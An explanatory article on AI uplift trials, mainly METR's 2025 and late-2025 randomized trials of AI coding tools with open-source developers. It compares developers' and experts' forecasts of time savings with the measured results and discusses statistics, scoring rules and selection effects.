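# Forecasts of AI uplift trials compared with their results

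## What an uplift trial measures and how its result is forecast

An uplift trial measures how much access to AI changes what people can do. Researchers sometimes ask people to predict the result, and the predictions can be far off. Before a 2025 trial of AI coding tools, experienced software developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning expected a cut of nearly 40%. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) found that the work took 19% longer with the tools. Forecasters have also underestimated AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the biosecurity experts and generalist forecasters thought that AI models would not match a leading team of virologists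 on a written test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the team by April 2025.

The coding forecasts were about people working with AI, while the virology forecasts were about a model answering questions by itself. A model can do very well alone and still help its users very little.

Uplift is the change in people's performance that access to AI causes, compared with doing the same work without it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "human uplift study" a misnomer because the change can be zero or negative. Organisations also use the word differently. The UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to bad actors and harmful tasks, whereas OpenAI has used the word for gains from one version of a model to the next (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, 2026).

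### How a trial works

Researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get AI. Those with AI form the AI arm, and the rest form the control arm. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. If a company's best programmers adopt a tool first, comparing users with non-users mixes up their talent with the effect of the tool. Random assignment spreads talent, motivation and task difficulty roughly evenly over the two arms, so a gap too large to be luck is probably due to the AI.

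In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups for eight weeks of laboratory work, 77 with AI models and the internet and 76 with the internet alone. Becker and colleagues randomized tasks instead of people. Their 16 developers did 246 tasks in all, each doing some with AI allowed and others without it, so the comparison did not depend on two groups of developers being equally skilled.

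The researchers also have to choose an outcome measure, the quantity they will compare between the arms. In the coding trial, this was the average time taken with AI divided by the average time without it, minus one, so a negative figure means time saved. In the laboratory trial, it was the share of people who completed three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus). A common way to compare such shares is the risk ratio, the success rate in the AI arm divided by the success rate in the control arm. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that AI doubled the success rate. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%), so the risk ratio was 0.79.

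If one more person in the AI arm had succeeded, that figure would have been 0.99. Researchers express the uncertainty in such a figure with a 95% interval, the range of effect sizes that the data leave plausible by the usual statistical convention. For the laboratory trial, the interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it. *Fundamental Statistics*, an open textbook, warns against reading such an interval as a 95% chance that the true value lies inside. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the study endlessly and calculated an interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect, provided that the assumptions behind the calculation held.

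The wider a trial's interval, the fewer forecasts it can rule out. A forecast that AI would double the novices' success rate would have been far from the estimated ratio of 0.79 but still inside the interval, so the trial could not have shown it was wrong. The coding trial rules out more forecasts. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran it, gives an interval from 2% to 39% longer with AI, which excludes any time saving with the tools of early 2025. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026.

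### Why a test of the model alone is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for a model, and is much cheaper and faster to run than a trial. It measures how well the model does when given a complete, well-posed problem. A person using the model at work has to decide what to ask, supply the relevant details, notice when an answer is wrong and act on the right one.

A language model can perform much better alone than people do when using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. The participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever it would normally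 use at home. When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better than the people using models. The groups did not differ detectably in how well they chose what to do.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model, but many users then left it out of their answers. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how people did, and a rerun with simulated patients in place of people was only a little more informative. The researchers could infer almost nothing about uplift from a model's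 own score of 95%. Much stronger models have since replaced these three and may be better at drawing out missing details.

Hong and colleagues note that experts write biology benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Laboratory work also involves physical skills, such as handling live cells, that no written test covers.

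A trial is the better measure of uplift, but it measures uplift only for the people, tasks and tools in the trial, at one time. It can also show that AI improved the chosen outcome without showing that this outcome is the one that matters. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives an example: a trial could prove that AI summaries save doctors time on paperwork without showing whether the summaries preserve the clinical meaning. People in the control group may also use AI, which would tend to hide some of its effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, lists two ways this can happen, through search engines with built-in AI and through participants who use chatbots after hours. Trials are also slow. In a separate note on the laboratory trial, METR (2026) counts four new frontier models that came out while the trial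 was running, and says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effects of AI on biology in the real world.

### What people predict, and who predicts it

The simplest forecast is an estimate of an effect's size. The economists and machine learning researchers in the coding trial each predicted the ratio between the times taken with and without AI.

A forecaster can instead predict the success rate in each arm. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked for both rates in the laboratory trial. The two rates are more informative than the expected effect alone, because readers can calculate the effect from the rates but not the reverse.

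Forecasts of when a model will reach a given capability, such as matching virologists on a written test, involve no control arm and no human user. If a model gets there sooner than forecast, the forecaster underestimated what models can do, but that alone does not show that the forecaster underestimated uplift.

The main question in other forecasts is whether AI will raise or lower some outcome. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, contrary to what professional recruiters had forecast.

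The forecasters differ in what they know. Participants know the work firsthand. Becker and colleagues asked each developer to estimate how long each task would take with and without AI, so the developers' 24% is an average of many predictions about individual tasks. Domain experts know the trial's subject professionally, as a virologist knows how to grow viruses, but usually have never met the participants. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its superforecasters for their results in tournaments on geopolitics, a different field from the one they were now predicting.

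An advance forecast is a prediction recorded before the forecaster could know the result, even if the trial has already started. Active Site, the nonprofit behind the laboratory trial, approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, when the novices were already at work. Parry and colleagues report that the forecasters answered before the results were in.

An after-the-fact estimate is a participant's judgement, after finishing the work, of how much AI helped. The developers in the coding trial still believed at the end that AI had saved them 20% of their time. This was more an error of perception than of prediction, because a developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and has to imagine how long it would have taken the other way.

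### How to read an error

A forecast overestimates uplift if it predicts more benefit from AI than the trial measured, and underestimates uplift if it predicts less. Benefit means less time when the trial measures time, and more successes when it measures a success rate. The developers forecast 24% less time and the result was 19% more, so they overestimated uplift by 43 percentage points. A forecast of 30% more time would have underestimated uplift, even though uplift in that trial was negative.

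A forecast of success rates can be wrong about either arm. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of people succeed in the control arm and 20% in the AI arm.

| | Control arm | AI arm | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial result | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 |
| Forecast wrong about the AI arm only | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 4 |
| Forecast wrong about the control arm only | 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4 |
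| Forecast twice too high in both arms | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2 |
| Forecast too high in both arms, most of all in the control arm | 30% | 45% | 15 points | 1.5 |

Suppose 10% of participants in a trial succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, a risk ratio of 2. A forecast with a ratio of 4 could overestimate success with AI or underestimate success without it, and the ratio alone does not show which. A forecast of 20% without AI and 40% with it gets the ratio right but predicts a difference of 20 percentage points, twice the actual 10. A forecast of 30% and 45% overestimates uplift in percentage points (15 instead of 10) but underestimates it as a ratio (1.5 instead of 2).

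*Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023) divides measures of effect into ratios and differences in this way. The better measure depends on the purpose. The difference shows how many extra people out of a hundred would succeed with AI, which a policymaker worried about dangerous skills may want to know. The ratio shows how many times higher the success rate is with AI, but when successes are rare, one or two people's results can change it a lot. A claim that forecasters overestimated uplift is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it refers to the difference or the ratio.

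### Why researchers collect forecasts

Once people know a result, they easily believe they expected it. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* retells how the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld demonstrated this in a 1949 review of research on American soldiers. He listed several findings, such as that men from the countryside had been in better spirits in the army than men from cities, and gave a sensible reason for each. Then he disclosed that the researchers had found the opposite. A written forecast guards against this hindsight because nobody can revise it to fit the outcome.

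A forecast also shows whether a result is surprising, and to whom. *Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019) argues that this is most useful for null results, which journals are reluctant to publish. Finding no clear effect is informative if experts had predicted a large one. A surprising result may also point to a flaw in the study's design, as Vivalt notes in The Conversation. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found that forecasters of social science experiments overestimate effects on average, so some overestimation is normal.

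Forecasts can make a trial's estimate of AI's effect more precise. Becker and colleagues used the developers' predictions of how long each task would take without AI as a measure of its difficulty, and adjusted for that difficulty when they estimated the effect. The developers made these predictions before the tasks were randomly assigned, so the assignment could not have influenced the predictions.

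Predictions also help researchers decide how many people a trial needs. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 200 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. For a rise from 10% to 40%, it needs only about 32. In planning the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of novices would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, and calculated that about 75 people in each arm would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of that size is likely to miss a much smaller effect.

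## Predictions of coding speed in the 2025 developer trial

The developers in METR's coding trial and a panel of outside experts both predicted much more uplift than the trial found. The 16 developers worked on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Their projects included scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell programming language. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for five years.

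METR wanted to study skilled people doing their normal work, because many earlier trials had used small invented exercises. In one of these, programmers wrote a basic web server and were 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues point out that little real software work is like this exercise, and that the model's training data probably contained similar code.

### How METR ran the trial

Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work they wanted to do anyway, and split large items into pieces of about two hours or less. After that, METR assigned each task to the AI arm or the control arm, in most cases by a simulated coin flip. If the developers had defined their tasks after learning the assignment, they could have made the AI tasks larger or smaller than the rest. They completed 136 tasks in the AI arm and 110 in the control arm, in whatever order they liked.

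In the AI arm, the developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and an agent that can search and change files, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models of early 2025. In the control arm, they could use search engines but not generative AI. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished task, which might have tempted them to cut corners or split their work into smaller pieces.

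As a formula, the trial's outcome measure is:

S = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Dividing the raw averages gives +34%, but this exaggerates the slowdown, because slightly harder tasks happened to land in the AI arm. The developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes without AI for the tasks that later went to the AI arm, and 106 minutes for the others. METR corrected for this with a regression:

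log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 for tasks in the AI arm and 0 for the rest, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The term ε covers everything else that affects the time. The coefficient β is the effect of AI on the logarithm of the time, and e^β − 1 converts it to a percentage change. The estimate of β was about 0.174, which means tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

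The developers reported their own times, which could have been wrong, so Becker and colleagues compared them with screen recordings. On the tasks that had recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the length of the recording and 24% by the developers' own figures. Other contributors had not yet reviewed 27 of the tasks when the study ended, so the time needed for final corrections was unknown. METR filled in these missing times with the average for each arm. As an extreme check, it then added an hour to every such task in one arm and nothing in the other. The slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which arm got the extra hour. Timing errors therefore seem unlikely to explain the result.

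### What the developers predicted

METR asked the developers to forecast how long each task would take with AI, assuming they used it as well as they could. Across all 246 tasks, the forecasts average about 112 minutes without AI and 85 minutes with it, or 24% less time. METR calculated this reduction from the two averages rather than averaging the percentage reductions for each task, so long tasks count for more than short ones.

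For the after-the-fact estimate, each developer entered a number for how AI had affected their overall speed, with 2 meaning twice as fast, 1 meaning no difference and 0.5 meaning half as fast. METR weighted the answers by the number of tasks each developer had completed to get the figure of 20% less time.

The drop from the developers' 24% forecast to their 20% after-the-fact estimate is weak evidence that they learned anything about AI's effect on their speed, because the two figures were measured so differently. The forecast combines hundreds of separate judgements about particular tasks, while the after-the-fact estimate combines only 16 overall impressions.

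### What the experts predicted

METR also asked for predictions from 34 economics experts, mostly academics and PhD students, and 54 machine learning experts from AI companies and universities. The experts read a description of the trial, a table with the size and age of each project, and figures on the developers' experience with AI tools. The trial was still running, so METR did not know the result either.

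Each expert predicted one number, the average time without AI divided by the average time with it. A prediction of 2 meant that AI would halve the time, and a prediction of 0.5 that AI would double it. The first version of the paper by Becker and colleagues gives the spread of the answers after conversion into percentage changes in time:

| | Economics experts | Machine learning experts |
|---|---|---|
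| Number of forecasts | 34 | 54 |
| Largest predicted saving | −80.0% | −88.9% |
| 25th percentile | −56.0% | −55.5% |
| Median | −37.5% | −33.3% |
| 75th percentile | −26.3% | −20.2% |
| Highest forecast | +81.8% | 0.0% |
| Mean | −38.7% | −38.0% |

None of the machine learning experts predicted a slowdown, and the least optimistic predicted no change. At least one economist predicted a slowdown of 82%, about four times what the trial measured. Three-quarters of the economists predicted a time saving of about 26% or more, so at most eight of the 34 could have predicted a slowdown. At least 80 of the 88 experts therefore expected AI to save time or make no difference.

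The experts gave only a best guess, without a range. An expert who predicted that AI would cut the time by a third may still have thought there was a one-in-ten chance of a slowdown. The table shows that very few experts predicted a slowdown, but not how many considered one possible.

### How METR paid for accuracy

To encourage careful answers, METR offered to pay each expert according to this rule:

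payment = max(0, $50 × (1 − (true answer − guess)²))

About a third of the experts had a maximum of $100 instead of $50. The guess and the true answer are both ratios of the time without AI to the time with it. A result of 19% more time corresponds to a ratio of 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84, so the $50 version works out as follows:

| Guess | Meaning | Squared error | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 19% more time | 0 | $50 |
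| 1 | No change | 0.03 | $49 |
| 1.5 | 33% less time | 0.44 | $28 |
| 1.6 | 37.5% less time | 0.58 | $21 |
| 2 | 50% less time | 1.35 | $0 |

An expert who guessed 2 would have owed METR about $17 if payments had not been floored at zero. Because of the floor, any guess above 1.84, meaning a prediction that AI would cut the time needed by more than about 46%, earned nothing. Judging by the 25th percentiles, at least a quarter of each group made such a prediction.

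The floor also makes the scoring rule improper. Under a proper rule, people can expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. With squared errors and no floor, the best answer is the average of the outcomes a person considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an expert sees a 60% chance that the true ratio is 1 and a 40% chance that it is 3, for an average of 1.8. Without the floor, the expert could expect to earn $2 by answering 1.8 and to lose $30 by answering 1. With the floor, answering 1.8 earns $10.80 on average and answering 1 earns $30. The expert does better by choosing the more likely outcome and ignoring the other, because errors beyond a certain size no longer reduce the payment.

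Becker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they chose the rule because it was simple and clear. The rule probably didn't cause the overestimates. The floor rewards people for answering close to the outcome they find most likely, so experts had reason to predict a large saving only if they thought one was likely. In the example, the floor even makes the answer less optimistic.

Converting ratios to percentages causes a different distortion. An expert might think AI is equally likely to halve the time a task takes (a ratio of 2) or double it (a ratio of 0.5). The average of the two ratios is 1.25, which converts to 20% less time. Averaging the times themselves, half the normal time and twice the normal time, gives 25% more time. The same belief therefore gives a speedup or a slowdown depending on when the conversion happens, because the reciprocal of an average is not the average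 of the reciprocals.

That example is extreme. An expert who gave equal chances to ratios of 1.2 and 2 would answer 1.6, which converts to 37.5% less time. Averaging the times directly gives 33% less. This difference of about 4 percentage points is small compared with an error of nearly 60. Averaging many experts' answers can cause the same problem, but it hardly affects the medians because the conversion keeps the same experts in the middle. The medians, 37.5% and 33.3% less time, are also far from the result.

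### How far the predictions were from the result

The developers' average forecast, their after-the-fact estimate, and both expert averages fall outside the trial's interval of 2% to 39% more time. Every forecast from the machine learning experts does too, because the highest was zero change.

| | Change in time | Distance from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 43 points |
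| Developers, after the study | −20% | 39 points |
| Economics experts | −39% | 58 points |
| Machine learning experts | −38% | 57 points |
| Trial result | +19% | |

The interval for the measured slowdown only narrowly excludes zero, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down is weaker than the evidence that they and the experts were too optimistic. METR (2025) makes the same distinction in a note on how it presented the trial. It considered giving its main chart a title about developers overestimating the speedup, but decided that this would give too little weight to the slowdown it had measured.

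On the regression's logarithmic scale, the confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.08, which is the typical size of the chance error in β. The estimate is 2.2 standard errors from zero effect, 5.7 from the developers' forecast, and more than eight from the experts' average forecasts.

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and critics have questioned whether the standard error is right. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, calls the error bars "made up". His main argument is that the developers chose the order of their tasks after they knew which ones allowed AI, so tiredness or practice could have affected one arm more than the other. The regression treats the unexplained part of each task's time as independent of the others. Becker and colleagues list task order among the factors they could not settle. No developer reported saving the control tasks for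 times when they had more energy, but METR did not see everything the developers did.

If the true standard error were twice as large, the interval would run from 13% less time to 62% more. It would then include a modest speedup, but all four average predictions would still lie outside it. A wider interval allows only for chance, and Recht is also worried about bias. For the developers' forecast of 24% less time to have been correct, something other than AI must have made the tasks in the AI arm take 57% longer than they otherwise would have. Fatigue and task order seem unlikely to have had so large an effect. Recht himself concludes that people are far too optimistic about the productivity gains from these tools. He also asked METR to publish the time for every task, and METR has since released the full dataset.

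A single trial also does not show how much the effect would vary if other researchers ran similar trials with other developers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* instead uses data on how much results vary among trials in medicine and economics. Depending on the assumptions, it estimates a 66% to 79% probability that AI slows developers down on average across such trials. One of its ranges for that average effect is from 55% less time to 193% more.

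The trial is fairly weak evidence about developers in general, even those using the tools of early 2025. Someone who believed that AI was saving most programmers a third of their time could reasonably keep some of that belief after reading the result. The forecasts still missed, because the experts were predicting the result of this particular trial, whose design they had read, and the reanalysis leaves the interval for this trial almost unchanged.

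### What the developers got right

The developers were much better at predicting which tasks would be long and which would be short. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks in the AI arm and 0.59 for tasks in the control arm, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The developers also had some idea of where AI would help. Becker and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by how much time the developers had expected AI to save. The slowdown was smaller in groups with larger forecast savings, and there was none in the top group, where the developers had expected to save at least a third of their time. The forecasts for that group were still far too optimistic, since AI saved roughly no time. But a developer's forecasts were useful for deciding which of two tasks to use AI for.

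The groups are small, and METR warns against drawing firm conclusions from any one of these comparisons. The same caution applies to the differences between developers. METR estimates that AI slowed down three-quarters of them and sped up the rest, but these estimates are based on an average of about 15 tasks per developer, and on only two tasks for one developer.

### Possible causes of the slowdown

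METR looked for explanations of the slowdown in screen recordings, surveys, interviews, and comparisons between groups of tasks. The first version of the paper by Becker and colleagues examines 20 possible factors. It finds evidence that five contributed and evidence against six, and leaves nine open. A revised version examines 21 factors and leaves ten open.

One of the five likely causes of the slowdown is the optimism that the developers showed in their forecasts. They were free to stop using AI whenever it wasn't helping, so in principle it should not have slowed them down. But they may have kept using it because they believed it was saving them time.

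The other four likely causes concern the work and the tools. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and it slowed them down more on the kinds of tasks they had most experience with. The projects were large and complex. Much of the knowledge needed to change them safely existed only in the developers' heads. The AI's code was also often not good enough. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of the developers said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted.

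The developers' own accounts are consistent with this. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw away all the changes and solved it by hand. Another compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know the right place in the code to make a change. Developers were more positive about AI on unfamiliar work. One was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a version of the code) for the first time, and thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. This was also an after-the-fact estimate, and such estimates were wrong on average in this trial.

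In the recordings, developers with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, about 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They were also idle somewhat more often. These shares may not represent the whole trial. Newman (2025) notes in *Not So Fast* that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from this analysis, partly because METR labelled the shorter recordings first to save money.

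#### Practice with the tools

A common objection is that the developers were still learning to use the AI tools. Of the 16, 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor. The programmer Simon Willison suspected that AI coding tools take far longer to learn than most people expect, and that the trial therefore mainly measured people who were still learning them.

The trial's data offer limited support for this. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who had not, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The paper reported that only one developer had more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and that developer worked faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study.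 AI had slowed this developer down. Counting both developers, the estimated speedup for those with more than 50 hours of experience falls from roughly 25% to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show what hundreds of hours of practice would do, and METR leaves that question open.

Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, replied to Willison that some earlier trials had found a speedup among developers with no more experience with AI tools than those in this trial. He added that very experienced users might gain more from AI partly because they had become worse at working without it, which would increase the measured uplift even if they were no faster with AI.

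The developers' lack of practice with the tools does little to excuse the expert forecasts, whatever its effect on the result, because Becker and colleagues had told the experts about the developers' experience. The early figures they sent understated that experience, putting the share of developers who had used Cursor at 25%. The experts therefore expected a large speedup from developers they believed were less practised than was actually the case. If the tools do take hundreds of hours to learn, the experts failed to allow for it.

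#### Unusual projects

The projects in the trial were older and larger than most software and had stricter quality standards, and their developers knew them unusually well. The result is therefore limited evidence about other programmers. Becker and colleagues write that AI could still have greatly sped up work on small new projects or on unfamiliar code, and Newman likewise thinks the trial tested the tools where they were weakest.

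The experts were given the age, size and popularity of the projects, and the developers were predicting their own work on code they knew very well, so neither group could have mistaken these projects for small new ones. Both groups may have known that the setting was hard for AI but underestimated how much this would matter.

#### Behaviour during the trial

The developers knew which tasks allowed AI, which could have changed how they worked. They might have tried especially hard without AI in order to outperform it. Newman argues that such an effect should fade as the novelty wears off, but the slowdown didn't fade. They might also have used AI more than they normally would. By his count, only 70 of the tasks came from developers who said they had used AI as normal. The rest came from developers who said they were experimenting with it or using it as much as possible. Those who reported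 normal use were also slower with AI, but by less. Overuse may therefore explain part of the 19% slowdown, but probably not the whole gap between the predicted and measured results.

The developers may also have taken longer with AI because they did more thorough work. They wrote 47% more code with AI relative to the forecast size of the task, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), and more code is not necessarily better. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, whereas this explanation implies that they should have been slowed down more. Although the forecasts were only about time, some developers may have found the work easier with AI and accepted the delay. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that mistaken beliefs about speed are the only reason.

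METR could not rule out that developers who relied heavily on AI had avoided the trial because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR heard no such concern while recruiting, but one participant said afterwards that they would be unlikely to take part again for that reason. Many developers felt the same way when METR repeated the trial with newer tools later in 2025.

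## The repeat developer trial and the loss of participants who expect large gains

METR began its second trial in August 2025. By then more open-source developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole programming task from a written instruction. Ten of the original 16 developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (each holding the code of one project). The new recruits' projects were more varied than those in the first trial, and some were smaller and less mature. METR again randomized tasks that the developers had chosen, but it cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

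*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR also considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because the developers who expected the most from AI were increasingly unwilling to work without it.

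### How high expectations lower the measured speedup

Developers who submitted a task to the trial risked having to do it without AI, and the more time they expected AI to save, the less they liked that risk. Some declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR thinks higher expectations were the main cause and the pay cut contributed. Expectations and pay both changed between the two trials, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

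Suppose Ana and Ben each have ten tasks that would take ten hours apiece without AI. AI halves the time for all of Ben's tasks and five of Ana's, and cuts it by a tenth for Ana's other five. Ben expects to save half his time, so he declines to join the trial. Ana joins but holds back three of the five tasks that AI would speed up most.

| Tasks included | Number of tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
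|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Ana's and Ben's | 20 | 200 | 120 | 40% |
| Ana's only | 10 | 100 | 70 | 30% |
| Ana's, without the three she holds back | 7 | 70 | 55 | 21% |

Even if Ana recorded her time perfectly, the trial would find a saving of about 21%, roughly half the true figure, because 13 of her 20 tasks never enter it. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the remaining seven.

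Selection of this kind lowers the estimate only if developers can partly tell where AI will help. If Ana had held back three tasks at random, her expected result would still have been 30%. Developers in the first trial had some idea of which tasks suited AI, and there is some sign that those in the second did too. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the outside analyst TFD (2026) estimates that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This is weak evidence, because TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly for the large gap it produced and gives no uncertainty intervals.

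It is hard to know how much speedup the trial missed. TFD estimates a saving of 6% for all developers together. The estimate rises to 20% if TFD assumes that half of the developers and half of the tasks were missing, and that the missing ones had gains near the top of the range in the data. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speedup and does not offer the 20% as a best guess. Half is probably too high for the tasks, since the 30% to 50% in METR's survey is the share of participants who held back *some* tasks. But the missing tasks may include some with far larger gains than any in the data, like the one that would take two hours instead of 20.

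Some developers also dropped tasks after learning the assignment. They were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of their control tasks. Unlike holding tasks back beforehand, this makes the two arms less comparable. If developers mostly gave up on the longest control tasks, the average time without AI would be too short and AI would look less useful than it was.

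The same selection can distort forecasts. When the developers who expect the most from AI don't take part, the participants' average forecast is lower than the average among developers in general. A later trial could therefore find a smaller gap between forecast and result even if developers had not become better at forecasting.

### Timing work with several agents

Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and some told METR they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

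Suppose a developer could do each of two tasks by hand in three hours. With AI, they start an agent on both at nine o'clock, switch between them, and finish both at eleven. They have done six hours of work in two, a saving of two-thirds, but if they record two hours for each task, the recorded saving is only one-third. They could divide the two hours between the tasks, but they would have to remember how much attention each one took. If one of the tasks belongs to the control arm, its recorded time may also include minutes spent checking on an agent.

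Amy Deng of METR (2026) tried a different method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff in January 2026. Deng counted each ten-minute period in which a person typed a message, and counted it only once even if several agents were running. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. The estimated time without AI was between about 1.5 and 13 times the time people spent. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

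Deng concludes that trials in which developers do one task at a time may understate what AI can do. But Deng treats the ratios as a soft upper limit on uplift, because people use Claude Code where they expect it to help and the language model's estimates of the time without AI were usually higher than people's own. With only seven people, the high ratio may also come more from that one person's work than from running agents in parallel.

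### Whether the early-2025 forecasts were wrong or early

The developers in the first trial forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, which is close to the 18% found in the repeat trial for those who returned. One could conclude that they were roughly right about the size of the saving but expected it too early.

The second trial is too imprecise to show whether AI saved the returning developers 24% of their time or none. On a logarithmic scale, their estimate is about half a standard error from a 24% saving and 1.4 standard errors from no saving. For the new recruits, a 24% saving is well outside the interval. Selection could explain the difference, but it would have to be strong. If a third of the new recruits' work was missing from the trial, AI would have had to cut the time for that work by 64% to bring the overall saving to 24%.

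There is better evidence that something changed between the trials. The estimate went from 19% more time to 18% less, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Better tools are a likely reason, but six of the original developers did not return, and those who did may have submitted different kinds of tasks.

Even if AI now saves these developers 24% of their time, their original forecasts were wrong, because the developers were predicting their work with the tools of early 2025. After finishing that work, they still believed AI had saved them 20%. Later improvements in the tools cannot make that belief correct, so at least part of the error came from misjudging the tools they already had.

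For someone planning a year ahead, the forecasts may still have been as useful as the first trial. The returning developers' later result was much closer to the forecast saving of 24% than to the first trial's slowdown of 19%. The new recruits' result was about equally far from both.

The first result seems to have made at least a few forecasters more cautious. Before METR reported the second trial, nine traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put the chance of a slowdown at about 49% in *By what percentage will using AI slowdown/speedup developers*. Almost none of the experts in the first trial had predicted a slowdown. The traders gave a 39% chance to a time saving of more than 5%, where the returning developers' estimate falls, and an 11% chance to one between zero and 5%, where the new recruits' estimate falls.

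### Later measurements in 2026

METR considered several ways to fix the trial. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each developer to one arm for all their tasks would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks. But even fewer enthusiasts would join if they might lose AI altogether, and the estimate would be less precise. METR could also give everyone the same task, so that nobody chooses what to submit.

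Surveys avoid the problem because nobody has to give up AI, but they rely on the kind of self-assessment that was wrong in the first trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents also put the figure at 1.3 times for March 2025 and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

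METR suspects these answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may have had unusual views on AI. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and is confident both had overstated the increase. METR (2026) also gives little weight to Anthropic's survey of its own staff, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

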